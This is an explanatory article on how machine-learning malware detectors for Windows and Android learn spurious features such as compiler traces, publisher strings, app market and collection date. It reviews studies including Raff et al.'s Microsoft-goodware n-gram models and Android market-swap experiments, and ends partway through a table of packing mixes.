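# Spurious features in security classifiers: compiler traces, sample source and other dataset artefacts

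## How a malware detector comes to rely on the wrong feature

A malware detector sorts files into malicious and harmless ones. Many detectors are classifiers, which use a statistical model trained on large collections of both kinds of file rather than a list of known threats. The model learns whatever features separate the two collections. Some of these reflect what the malicious programs do, such as encrypting documents or recording keystrokes. Others are artefacts, which are traces of how people built, packaged or collected the files, such as the compiler version or the website from which researchers downloaded the harmless samples. An artefact is a spurious feature if it predicts the correct label in the training data but has no stable link to whether a program is malicious. A detector that relies on a spurious feature can score well in tests and fail on files from elsewhere.

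### Static detectors and the files they learn from

Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, patterns that an analyst writes to match one known threat. Writing signatures takes labour, and each matches little beyond the threat it was written for. A classifier should also work on files that nobody has examined, and such files are common. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, cite a measurement in which 94% of the applications on a sample of 100 million machines appeared on only one machine.

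Dynamic analysis runs a suspect file, usually inside a virtual machine, and records its system calls, its network traffic and the changes it makes. This comes closest to the behaviour of interest, but it is slow, and some malware behaves differently when it detects a virtual machine. A static detector is faster because it examines the file's contents without running it. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Zipf-Gramming*, describe a static detector that the US federal government has used for several years. Many of their deployments require a model smaller than 2 megabytes, an answer within 10 milliseconds and a throughput of several gigabytes per second. The only approach they found fast enough was a classifier over short byte sequences. It serves as a first filter, passing suspicious files to slower models or a human analyst.

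Training a malware detector requires labelled files. Malware is easier to collect than harmless software, or goodware, because volunteers upload it to public repositories and researchers run honeypots, machines they deliberately leave open to infection. Goodware does not spread by itself, and in 2020 Raff and Nicholas knew of no work on how to gather a representative sample of it. An expert may need around ten hours to characterise a single malicious program, so developers usually label files using the verdicts of antivirus products. They commonly upload each file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with several dozen such products. They then label the file malware if more than 30% of the products flag it, label it goodware if none does, and discard it otherwise. Raff and Nicholas point out that this removes the hardest files from both the training and test data, which inflates the measured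 accuracy even without spurious features.

### What a Windows program file contains

Windows programs and libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Multimodal Techniques for Malware Classification* (2025) cites a 2020 Kaspersky report which found that nearly 90% of the malware detected each day was in this format. A PE file starts with headers, which hold the information Windows needs to load the program, followed by sections of code and data. Some files also have data appended at the end. The layout in Ochsenmeier (2024), *Windows Portable Executable*, shows this appended data and the certificate as separate parts.

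| Part of the file | What it holds | What mostly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A remnant of MS-DOS, normally with a message that the program cannot run there | The linker's default |
| Rich header | Build-tool metadata: which Microsoft tools, in which versions, produced the file | The developer's tools |
| PE header and section table | Machine type, linker version, size of the code, address of the first instruction, names and sizes of the sections | The build tools and the program |
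| Code section (usually .text) | Machine instructions | The source code, the compiler and the standard libraries |
| Imports | Functions in other libraries, including those of Windows, that the program calls | The program's behaviour, and the compiler's support code |
| Strings | Readable text anywhere in the file: messages, web addresses, company names | The author, the libraries and the tools |
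| Padding | Filler bytes between the end of one section and the start of the next | The linker |
| Appended data (overlay) | Bytes after the last section; installers often keep their contents here | The packaging |
| Signing certificate | A digital signature that identifies the publisher | Whether the publisher signs its software |

A program's code and imports bear most directly on what it does, while much of the rest of the file reflects how it was built. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a paper on a public dataset for training static detectors, describes a header that contains the linker version as well as the code size and entry address. A classifier given the whole header therefore receives the linker version too. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) argues that many PE fields reflect compilers, build tools and development environments rather than malicious intent. The paper's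 own detector uses nine families of static features, including header fields, imports, the Rich header, strings, and short sequences of bytes or instructions.

### Byte n-grams, feature weights and packing

A byte n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive bytes. Raff and Nicholas give the example of the four bytes DE AD BE EF, which contain the 2-grams DEAD, ADBE and BEEF. Each n-gram becomes one feature, often with the value 1 if the file contains it and 0 if it does not. N-grams can be extracted from any file, even a malformed one, without knowing its format. Extraction also discards the position of the bytes, so a sequence from the padding or the certificate counts the same as one from the code.

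There are 256ⁿ possible byte n-grams, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for n = 6. Real collections contain far fewer, but still too many to use. *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis* (2020) reports more than 2.5 billion different 6-grams in 10,896 malware files, of which the study kept only the 817,785 that appeared in at least 100 files. Raff and colleagues, who obtain the best accuracy with n-grams of 6 to 8 bytes, also start with the most frequent ones. This filter removes sequences too rare to help much with new files, but it also favours the bytes that a compiler or an installer puts into every program over malicious routines, which may occur in only one malware family.

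A 6-gram carries little meaning by itself, because one x86 instruction can take up to 15 bytes and a simple function compiles to dozens of instructions. Even so, Raff and Nicholas report that n-gram detectors remained effective on software up to three years newer than their training data. Some byte sequences evidently remain predictive over time. This does not show that they reflect a program's behaviour, because compilers and standard libraries also stay in use for years.

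The simplest model over such features is linear. It gives each feature j a weight wⱼ and adds up a score for the file:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j and D is the number of features. A positive score means malware and a negative score means goodware. Training looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(sᵢ, yᵢ) + λR(w)

The sum runs over the training files. The label yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for goodware, and the loss ℓ, for example log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)), grows as the score moves towards the wrong label. The term R(w) penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If R(w) is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (L1, or lasso), training reduces many weights to exactly zero, which removes their features from the model. No term in the formula measures a file's behaviour, so a feature receives weight if it reduces the error on the training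 files, whatever the reason for its association with the label.

Packing makes the choice of features harder still. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and places it in a new file with a small routine that restores the original when the file runs. Until then, static analysis can examine only the wrapper and a block of unreadable data. According to Mohammed and Zhang, packers such as UPX, Themida and VMProtect often change the import table and the entropy of the sections (a measure of how random their bytes look), and may rewrite or remove the Rich header. Malware authors pack their programs to hinder analysis, but commercial developers also pack theirs to protect their code from competitors or to shrink a download. In the usual datasets, packed malware far outnumbers packed goodware, so packing predicts the label.

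Raff and Nicholas say that packing alone is not enough to call a file malicious. They also cite a large study by Aghakhani and colleagues, which found that many packers lower a file's entropy, although packing is commonly assumed to raise it. The same study found that static models can still tell packed malware from packed goodware if the packers are not too novel and the training data properly account for them.

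### Spurious features and shortcut learning

The broader theory of such failures comes from research on deep learning, much of it on images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. In one of its examples, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital's pneumonia rate.

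Geirhos and colleagues attribute this reliance on the wrong feature to how classifiers learn. A classifier can do well in training with any feature that separates the classes in the training data. Once it has found a simple predictor, learning more features usually reduces the loss very little, and the usual optimisation methods tend to find simple functions. Larger datasets rarely remove the shortcut, because systematic biases persist in them. The difference in simplicity between the shortcut and the intended feature seems even greater in malware detection, because a build-tool trace can be a constant string of bytes, while malicious behaviour extends over many instructions, comes in many variants and may be hidden by packing.

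*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) defines spurious correlations as artefacts unrelated to the security problem that create shortcut patterns for separating the classes. The model adapts to these patterns instead of solving the task. For example, if the attacks used to train a network intrusion detector come largely from one region of the network, the model may learn a range of IP addresses rather than a general pattern of attack. The paper adds that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and a valid signal for another, so a developer has to define the purpose in advance.

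A purely statistical definition is wider. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a study of text classifiers, count a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated if, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

Any informative feature satisfies this condition, including malicious behaviour itself. The formula doesn't test whether the link is unstable, so for malware that has to be judged from knowledge of the files. Ravuru and Srivastava distinguish a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but a model trained on those pairs may not use the word. They edited suspect patterns out of the sentences and measured how the predictions changed. The language model BERT depended on nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa on six. A dataset can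 therefore contain a spurious feature that one model uses and another ignores. The term shortcut learning applies only where a model relies on the feature.

Sampling bias means that the collected files do not represent those the detector will have to classify. It is a common cause of spurious features, though Arp and colleagues note that there are others. It can also weaken a detector without introducing a spurious feature. For example, a detector trained on a dataset with hardly any ransomware will probably be weak on ransomware.

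Drift is change over time, as when Windows gains new functions, compilers generate different code, developers stop using some libraries, and malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection. It can make a feature unreliable even if that feature was a sound sign of malice when the developer trained the detector. A detector that relies on a spurious feature, by contrast, can fail on the day of its release, on files of the same age as its training files but from a different source. The two problems can overlap, for instance when a compiler update removes an artefact the detector relied on.

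### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of malware and goodware files, and only two features matter. One is an artefact, say a byte string that a particular compiler leaves in its output. The other is a real behaviour, say code that injects itself into another process. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Artefact | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Present in training goodware | 90% | 10% |
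| Present in training malware | 5% | 40% |
| Ratio between the classes | 18 | 4 |
| Log-ratio weight | ln 18 ≈ 2.9, towards goodware | ln 4 ≈ 1.4, towards malware |
| Accuracy if used alone | 92.5% | 65% |

The log-ratio is the weight that naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, gives to the presence of a feature. The artefact's weight is about twice the behaviour's. A rule that labels files with the artefact as goodware and all others as malware is right on 90% of the goodware and 95% of the malware, which gives the 92.5%.

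Using both features does not help. Naive Bayes also counts a missing feature as evidence: a missing artefact adds ln(0.95/0.10) ≈ 2.25 towards malware, and a missing behaviour adds ln(0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.41 towards goodware. A file with both the artefact and the malicious behaviour scores 1.39 − 2.89 = −1.50 and is classified as goodware. A file with neither scores 2.25 − 0.41 = 1.84 and is classified as malware. The behaviour's weight has the right sign but is too small to change any verdict.

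Now the detector is deployed on computers whose owners install software from many publishers. Only 30% of the goodware there carries the artefact, and the malware is unchanged. On equal numbers of goodware and malware files, accuracy falls to (30 + 95)/2 = 62.5%. A detector that used only the behaviour would still have been 65% accurate.

Malware is rare in practice, which makes the problem much worse. In a set of 10,000 files, suppose 100 are malicious. Of the 9,900 harmless files, 70% lack the artefact, which produces 6,930 false alarms. The detector also catches 95 of the 100 malicious files, so about one alarm in 74 is genuine. If the artefact were still as common as in training, there would be 990 false alarms. The detection rate is unchanged, so a developer who tested the detector only on new malware would not notice the problem. If the artefact instead marked malware, such as a packer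 popular among attackers, the detector would miss malware when attackers stopped using it.

### Why a random split hides the fault

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle the collected files, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. This guards against overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of the training files that do not recur in the test files. It does not guard against an artefact of the whole collection, because a random split leaves the artefact in about 90% of the test goodware and 5% of the test malware, just as in training. The expected test accuracy is therefore again 92.5%. A larger test set reduces the standard error, from about 0.6 percentage points with 2,000 files to about 0.06 with 200,000, but does not correct the error caused by the artefact. Neither does repeating the split with a different shuffle.

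Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the effect with images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned the positions. It classified new images with the same arrangement very well, but did no better than guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original data, one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels and one on location, and no test on images with the same regularities can distinguish them.

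In the malware example, the random split does further harm because developers commonly choose between models by test score. They would choose the model that relied on the artefact over one that relied on the behaviour, which would score 65% on the test but raise 990 false alarms in use instead of 6,930.

Training on older files and testing on newer ones is a stricter procedure, and Raff and colleagues use several such splits for their production model. It removes the unfair advantage of training on files newer than the test files, and it can expose an artefact that fades over the period. However, if the old and new files reached the dataset through the same channels, an artefact of those channels will be present in both the training and test sets, and the test score will still reflect it.

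## Sample source: detectors that learn where a file was collected

Researchers rarely get the malware and goodware for a dataset from the same place. They download malware from public repositories, and the easiest goodware to collect is the software already installed on a computer. The two classes then differ in origin as well as behaviour, and a classifier can separate them by origin alone. This has happened with both Windows programs and Android apps. In some Android datasets the malware and goodware also date from different years, so a classifier can separate them by age in much the same way.

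### Goodware from Windows installations

*An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2016) compares two collections of PE files. Group A follows the method of most earlier studies. Its malware comes from VirusShare, a public repository, and nearly all of its goodware comes from installations of Windows XP, 7 and 10. The goodware also includes 1,195 programs from portablefreeware.com and from Cygwin and MinGW, two toolkits for running or building Unix-style software on Windows.

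Models trained on Group A did well in cross-validation, which repeats the random split several times, but poorly on new files. So the team obtained a second collection, Group B, from an industry partner. *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, a follow-up on the same files by Zak, Raff and Nicholas, describes the partner as an anti-virus company. Group B is meant to represent the programs commonly seen on desktop computers, excluding Microsoft's own. A third source, the repository Open Malware, supplied malware for testing only.

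| | Training malware | Training goodware | Test malware | Test goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 175,875 | 269,431 (268,236 from Windows) | 43,967 | 21,854 (all from Windows 8) |
| Group B | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 37,349 |
| Open Malware | none | none | 81,733 | none |

The Group A test was careful by the usual standards. Its goodware came from a version of Windows that was not in the training set, and no two files in the study had the same checksum.

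The features were the 200,000 byte 6-grams that occurred in the most files. The team trained logistic regression, a linear model with the logarithmic loss given earlier, with an L1 penalty and with an elastic-net penalty, which combines L1 with a second penalty on the size of the weights. When several features often occur together, L1 usually keeps only one or a few of them, while the elastic net keeps more. The accuracies below are for the elastic-net model and give malware and goodware equal weight. For Open Malware, which contains no goodware, the figure is the share of files detected.

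| Test files | Model trained on Group A | Model trained on Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99.6% | 87.0% |
| Group B | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| Open Malware | 97.2% | 81.2% |

The Group A model was almost perfect on its own test set but scored 68.1% on Group B, where guessing would score 50%. Raff and colleagues report that it called most files malware. If it detected the malware in Group B as well as it did in Open Malware (97.2%), it was right on only roughly 39% of the goodware, since (97.2 + 39.0)/2 = 68.1, and called the other 61% malware.

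The Group A model's detection rate on Open Malware was 16 percentage points higher than the Group B model's. Testing on Open Malware alone would have given the wrong ranking, because it contains no goodware on which a model could raise false alarms.

A different learning algorithm did no better. The team also trained boosted decision trees on a few hundred selected n-grams, following a widely copied method by Kolter and Maloof. Trained on Group A, this model scored 99.1% on the Group A test set and 62.0% on Group B.

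### "Microsoft Corporation" in the n-grams

The first sign of a problem in the model itself was how few features it needed. Raff and colleagues trained a series of models with a gradually weaker penalty, so that each could use more features than the last. On Group A, an L1 model with an average of only ten 6-grams (six-byte sequences) reached 91% accuracy in cross-validation. The team found it highly unreasonable that so few sequences could separate malicious from harmless programs so well. With about 40 features, elastic-net models reached 94% on Group A and 72% on Group B. Accuracy on Group A passed 99% by 2,000 features, whereas on Group B it levelled off at 95% with 10,000.

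They then decoded the selected n-grams as text. Many Windows programs contain a version block, which records the publisher, the product name and a copyright notice. Text in this block takes two bytes per character, and the second is zero for ordinary Latin letters, so a 6-gram covers three characters. For example, the bytes 20 00 4D 00 69 00 are a space followed by "Mi". The most strongly penalised L1 model for Group A used sixteen 6-grams, including this one and others that read "Cor", "orp", "rpo" and "ora". These are pieces of "Microsoft Corporation", which appears in most programs that come with Windows. The elastic-net model also selected "Mic", "icr", "ros" and "oso", along with fragments of "copyright".

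Some of the unreadable sequences also point to Microsoft. One of the sixteen that the model selected, 4C 00 16 00 01 00, matches the start of a company-name entry in the version block. Each text entry there begins with its total length in bytes, the length of its value in characters, and a code for the type of data. Here the value has 22 characters (16 in hexadecimal), which is the length of "Microsoft Corporation" with its closing zero. A company-name entry with that value takes up exactly 76 bytes (4C in hexadecimal).

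Several of the 6-grams selected from Group B were instead pieces of "KERNEL32.DLL", the name of a Windows system library, and of function names beginning "GetProc". These come from the import table and relate more closely to what a program does, although many harmless programs import from the same library.

Raff and colleagues also trained models on readable strings instead of n-grams. The Group A string model matched the n-gram model on both test sets, but the Group B string model did worse on both, so the Group B n-grams probably held some information beyond text. The strings were single-byte text, which would not include the two-byte company name in the version block. That the Group A model did as well without this name suggests that other text in Windows files also indicates their origin, and that deleting the version block would not have been enough to remove the signal.

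### Why the model calls an unfamiliar file malware

Nearly all the harmless files in Group A come from one publisher, while the malicious files come from many authors and have much less in common. The simplest rule that fits these data is to label a file harmless if it shows signs of that publisher and malware otherwise.

In a linear model, the pieces of "Microsoft Corporation" get negative weights, while features found in almost every PE file can together give each file a small positive starting score. A program from another publisher lacks the Microsoft features, so its score stays positive and the model classifies it as malware without detecting anything malicious. The same happens to the file with neither feature in the worked example. Raff and colleagues conclude that the Group A model answers the question "is it a windows executable?" rather than whether a file is malware. Zak and colleagues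 call the fault "Microsoft vs not-Microsoft".

The 1,195 harmless programs from other publishers provide a direct check, because they were in the training set with the correct label and the model should have classified almost all of them correctly. Instead, it flagged 39% of the Cygwin and MinGW files and 43% of those from portablefreeware.com as malware. It still got more than half of them right, so it had either learned some other sign of goodware or memorised features of these files.

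Training did not correct these errors because they had little effect on overall accuracy. The 1,195 files made up 0.4% of the training goodware, and misclassifying about 500 of them lowers accuracy on the 445,306 training files by about a tenth of a percentage point. A few counterexamples therefore do not stop a model from learning a shortcut that works on nearly all the other files.

### Training on the partner's files

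The model trained on Group B scored 87.0% on the Group A test set, although it had seen no Microsoft programs in training. Both models used the same method and kind of feature, so the difference must come largely from the training data. The Group B model was still less accurate on files from other sources than on files from its own source, and Raff and colleagues suspect it too had overfitted to some degree.

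Labelling errors do not explain the results. The team scanned Group B with the antivirus program ClamAV and sent samples of the disputed files to VirusTotal. They estimate that at most 0.9% of the test goodware was really malware, which would change test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Differences in the malware may explain some of the fall from 99.6% to 68.1%. According to ClamAV's labels, adware was almost as common as trojans in the Group B training set (77,613 files against 83,701) but rare in Group A's (1,924 against 80,246), so a detector trained on Group A had seen little adware. This ordinary sampling bias cannot explain the false alarms on the 1,195 harmless programs, which were in Group A's own training set.

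Collecting more files from the same source helped only a little. A model trained on the smaller Group B test set, with 77,349 files, reached 84.4% on the Group A data. Training on 400,000 files from the same partner raised this to 87% and detection of Open Malware from 80% to 81%.

Group B has its own biases. An antivirus company's collection depends on how it gathers files and on its contracts with customers, just as a public repository depends on what volunteers choose to upload. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several sets that do not share a bias, which is a form of cross-source test.

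The follow-up study trained only on Group B, because the Group A goodware had proved insufficient. Zak and colleagues trained models on n-grams of disassembled instructions, which earlier papers had reported as effective, and found that the models did badly on files unlike their training data. They found no earlier detection study that had tested such static features on a company's production data. They suggest that the earlier good results may be due to the use of Microsoft goodware, but they did not rerun those studies to check.

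A released tool seems to have had the same fault. The Adobe Malware Classifier uses seven features from the file's structure, such as the size of its resources and its number of sections. Its developers trained it on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 harmless ones, and the harmless files came largely from Windows. *EMBER* reports that the classifier flagged 53% of the goodware in the paper's test set and missed 8% of the malware. A model that recognises Microsoft files would produce this pattern of frequent false alarms and few missed detections. However, the classifier was several years old by then, and *EMBER* leaves open whether biased training data, outdated training data or both caused the errors.

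### How public datasets choose their goodware

Instead of collecting goodware from Windows installations, *EMBER* used files available on VirusTotal that no antivirus product flagged at the time of collection. For malware, Anderson and Roth required detections from more than 40 products. Both classes could therefore be found on one service, and the goodware no longer came mostly from a single publisher. But this labelling rule, like the 30% rule described earlier, leaves out the hardest files, and the paper calls the dataset relatively "easy".

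Its successor matches the two classes much more closely. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected the files for *EMBER2024* over 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024. Each week, they drew equal numbers of malicious and harmless files of each type from those first submitted to VirusTotal that week. Every week contributes 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless 32-bit Windows programs, and 5,000 of each for 64-bit Windows. Without this balance, a classifier could have used file type to predict the label.

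The team also dropped near-duplicates within each week, using a hash that gives similar values to similar files. They scanned the supposed goodware again at least 30 days after its first submission and kept only files with no detections. To label a file malicious, they required detections from at least five products whose makers had no known relationship, such as a shared scanning engine. This threshold is much lower than EMBER's 40, but the dataset still leaves out files with some detections but too few for a malicious label. A separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files, which no product detected at first, partly makes up for the loss of difficult cases.

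The design used by Joyce and colleagues removes the collection channel and the week of arrival as easy predictors of the label. The goodware is still not a random sample of what people have on their computers, because someone had to submit each file to VirusTotal. Individual publishers and build tools may also remain more common in one class than in the other. The new feature set gives a model more ways to identify them, since it includes Rich header entries and details of each file's signing certificate. Other causes of spurious features would need separate tests.

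### Android apps and the markets they come from

Researchers often take Android samples from AndroZoo, a collection of apps from Google Play, other app markets (several of them Chinese) and malware repositories. It records how many antivirus products flag each app. Arp and colleagues found that an app drawn at random from AndroZoo has about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, but an app with at least ten detections has about a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. A researcher who samples apps with no detections as goodware and apps with many as malware will therefore get two classes that come mostly from different markets. The team found a similar bias in the dataset published with DREBIN, an Android malware detector.

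To measure the effect, the researchers built two datasets around the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, Anzhi and AppChina, and the second added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Each malicious app had been flagged by at least ten antivirus products. They trained a linear classifier on each dataset, once with each of two feature sets. DREBIN covers the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. OPSEQS covers sequences of instruction codes.

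| Measure | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are genuine) | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall (share of malware detected) | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

When the malware came from Google Play, recall fell by almost 12 percentage points for DREBIN and almost 15 for OPSEQS. Accuracy hardly changed because only 1,000 of the 11,000 apps in each dataset were malicious, so even a detector that labelled every app harmless would have been 91% accurate. DREBIN missed about 36 malicious apps in the first dataset and 154 in the second, and the additional 118 errors are only 1.1% of the 11,000 apps.

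The fall in recall may mean that the model recognised markets, or that malware on Google Play is harder to detect because it has got past Google's own checks. The model's weights are better evidence that it recognised markets, because the address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to goodware. That address reveals where an app was published without showing that the app is harmless. OPSEQS lost even more recall, although the instruction codes it uses contain no web addresses. Either app code differs between markets or the Google Play malware was harder to detect, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

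### Swapping the markets

A later experiment comes closer to separating them. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) began with a discrepancy between two respected Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both follow the rules of TESSERACT, an influential guide to evaluating malware detectors, which requires training apps to be older than test apps, both classes to cover the same time window, and the share of malware to be realistic. Yet five detectors consistently scored higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent over the same years, 2014 to 2018. One difference was the source of the apps. Nearly all of APIGraph's goodware is available on Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare. In Transcendent, about half of the malware is on Google Play.

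To isolate this factor, the team took 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play and the same numbers from all other markets in AndroZoo combined. They varied only which market each class came from. Every training set had 10,000 apps of each class, and every test set had 4,500 harmless and 500 malicious apps. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, for DREBIN and for HCC, a neural network that also learns from malware family labels. Each score is an average over three samples.

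| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes from Google Play | Both from Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Both classes from other markets | Both from other markets | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Both classes from Google Play | Both from other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Both classes from other markets | Both from Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
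| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Markets swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |

DREBIN scored 0.899 when the goodware came from Google Play and the malware from other markets, compared with 0.776 and 0.658 when both classes came from the same market. Swapping the sources also produced a high score, 0.829. Google Play malware being harder to detect cannot explain that score, because the malware in that test came from Google Play.

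The team then tested the detectors trained on Google Play goodware with the markets swapped, so that the malware came from Google Play and the goodware from other markets. All five had F1 scores between 0.061 and 0.082. Flagging every app in this test set would give a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. The trained detectors did worse because they tended to classify Google Play malware as harmless and harmless apps from other markets as malicious. This is strong evidence that they had learned to recognise the market. An analyst might accept an unofficial market as one sign of risk, but a detector that relies on it this heavily has learned little else that helps it detect malware when the markets change.

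The third and fourth rows of the table show a different problem, sampling bias without a spurious feature. When both training classes come from Google Play, the model cannot use the market to predict the label. It still does badly on apps from other markets, because both goodware and malware differ between markets and the training data contains too few examples of what is typical elsewhere.

Training on both markets largely solved this problem as long as each class contained the same mix of markets. With half of each class from Google Play and half from elsewhere, DREBIN scored 0.740 on Google Play apps and 0.659 on the others, close to its results when trained on each market separately. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend using the same mix of markets in both classes and reporting test results separately for each market. A combined score hides the difference between markets, because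 it lies between the two scores and shifts towards the score for the market with more test apps.

The experiment did not control for the age of the apps because the team had too few from each period to divide them by both market and date. If apps from other markets were older or newer on average than those from Google Play, some of the apparent market effect could be due to age.

Such mixed datasets are common. Chow and colleagues examined 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets, which 154 of the papers used. More than half of the datasets mixed apps from different sources.

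### Collection date as a mark of source

Public malware collections usually stop growing after their release, while anyone can download current apps from Google Play. A researcher who combines the two gets old malware and new goodware. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) lists six published detectors with this mismatch. One of them, DroidDeep, used malware from 2011 to 2017 and goodware from 2020, and had a reported accuracy of 99.5%.

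In this case, the training set itself links a file's age to its label, and a random split reproduces the link in the test set. An Android app's permissions and system calls reveal its approximate age because Android changes from version to version. This problem differs from drift, where a detector trained on older files has to classify newer ones.

The team collected 33,000 malicious and 132,000 harmless apps from AndroZoo, dated 2010 to 2020. They built balanced datasets from different periods and tested three published detection methods with ten-fold cross-validation. DREBIN's results were as follows.

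| Malware | Goodware | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Accuracy was about 99% whenever the periods differed, whichever class was older. To find out why, Liu and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributed to DREBIN's classifications. DREBIN is a linear model, so a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value in the app, averaged over the test apps. They looked in particular at features that Google added to Android or removed from it during the decade.

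One feature was a component for displaying Google's advertisements, which became available in 2013. It was among the strongest signs of goodware when the goodware was new and the malware old, with an average contribution of 0.92, but became a sign of malware, at 0.59, when the ages were reversed. The component does the same thing in both cases, so the reversal must come from how the team chose the apps.

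A less obvious case is a function that reads a phone's device identifier. Malware may call it to track a victim, and earlier studies had listed it as a sign of malicious behaviour. Google has discouraged its use since 2017, when it introduced replacements. The function contributed 0.44 towards malware in the dataset with old malware, but slightly towards goodware, at 0.05, in the dataset with old goodware. A feature can therefore look like sensible evidence of malicious behaviour when the model uses it mainly as a sign of the app's age.

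The pattern extended well beyond these examples. When the malware was new and the goodware old, a recently added feature was among the ten most important for 93% of the malicious apps, but for only 10% of the harmless ones. When the periods were reversed, the figures were 18% and 90%. But features tied to a period were also prominent when both classes covered the whole decade, and a withdrawn feature was then among the top ten for 83% of the malware. Finding such features among the most important therefore does not prove that a model relies on age, since some of them also reflect behaviour.

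The decisive test was again a swap, in which Liu and colleagues took the model trained on old malware and new goodware and tested it on new malware and old goodware. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 14%. The model trained the other way round fell to 9%, when guessing would have been right half the time. This second model had become a fairly accurate detector of new apps, because 91% of its labels matched the age pattern in its training data, with new apps labelled malware and old apps labelled goodware.

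The other two methods gave similar results. On the dataset with old malware and new goodware, all six models, from a linear classifier to neural networks, were more than 98% accurate. So the choice of learning algorithm made little difference, as with the Windows files of Group A.

Matching the two classes by date prevents this only if the dates are reliable, and for Android apps they often are not. Researchers often use the date the app's code file was last modified, but attackers can easily change it, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Another common choice is the date VirusTotal first received the app. Chow and colleagues compared this date with the upload date on Google Play for about 430,000 apps published from 2021 to 2023. On a scale where 1 means identical monthly distributions, the average similarity for each year was between 0.13 and 0.23. A constant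 delay between publication and submission did not explain the difference. For malware published in 2023, the VirusTotal dates matched the upload dates no better than randomly assigned later dates did.

Old malware also circulates for years, as the team's industrial partners confirmed, so a file can be new to a scanning service long after its author built it. EMBER2024 matches malware and goodware by the week they were first submitted to VirusTotal. This ensures that both classes reached the service at the same time, but the files in one class could still be older than those in the other.

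## Compiler identity, packing and certificates: one detector trained on six dataset mixes

Malware and goodware from the same source and period still differ in how their developers built and packaged them. Packing is the best-studied of these differences. Since packed malware usually far outnumbers packed goodware, the obvious remedy is to add packed goodware. Mohammed and Zhang examined what a detector relies on as the packed share of the goodware rises from 0% to 100%.

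### Six mixes from one collection

The files come from *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), an earlier study of packing by Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues. They took Windows programs from a commercial security vendor and from EMBER, and discarded those whose label sources disagreed. To find packed files, they ran the programs and watched for code that a program wrote to memory and then executed. They also searched the files for the signatures of known packers. The final collection has 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed harmless files and 4,396 unpacked harmless files.

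The dataset contains no unpacked malware. The team's tools detected no packing in 5,752 malicious files, but when the team checked 20 of them by hand, 18 were packed, so they left out all 5,752.

Mohammed and Zhang used 8,792 files in each run. Half were packed malware, and the other half were goodware in one of six mixes. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a rule that calls every packed file malware and every unpacked file goodware.

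| Share of goodware that is packed | Unpacked goodware | Packed goodware | Accuracy of "packed means malware" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,396 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 3,517 | 879 | 90% |
| 40% | 2,637 | 1,758 | 80% |
| 60% | 1,758 | 2,637 | 70% |
| 80% | 879 | 3,517 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 4,396 | 50% |

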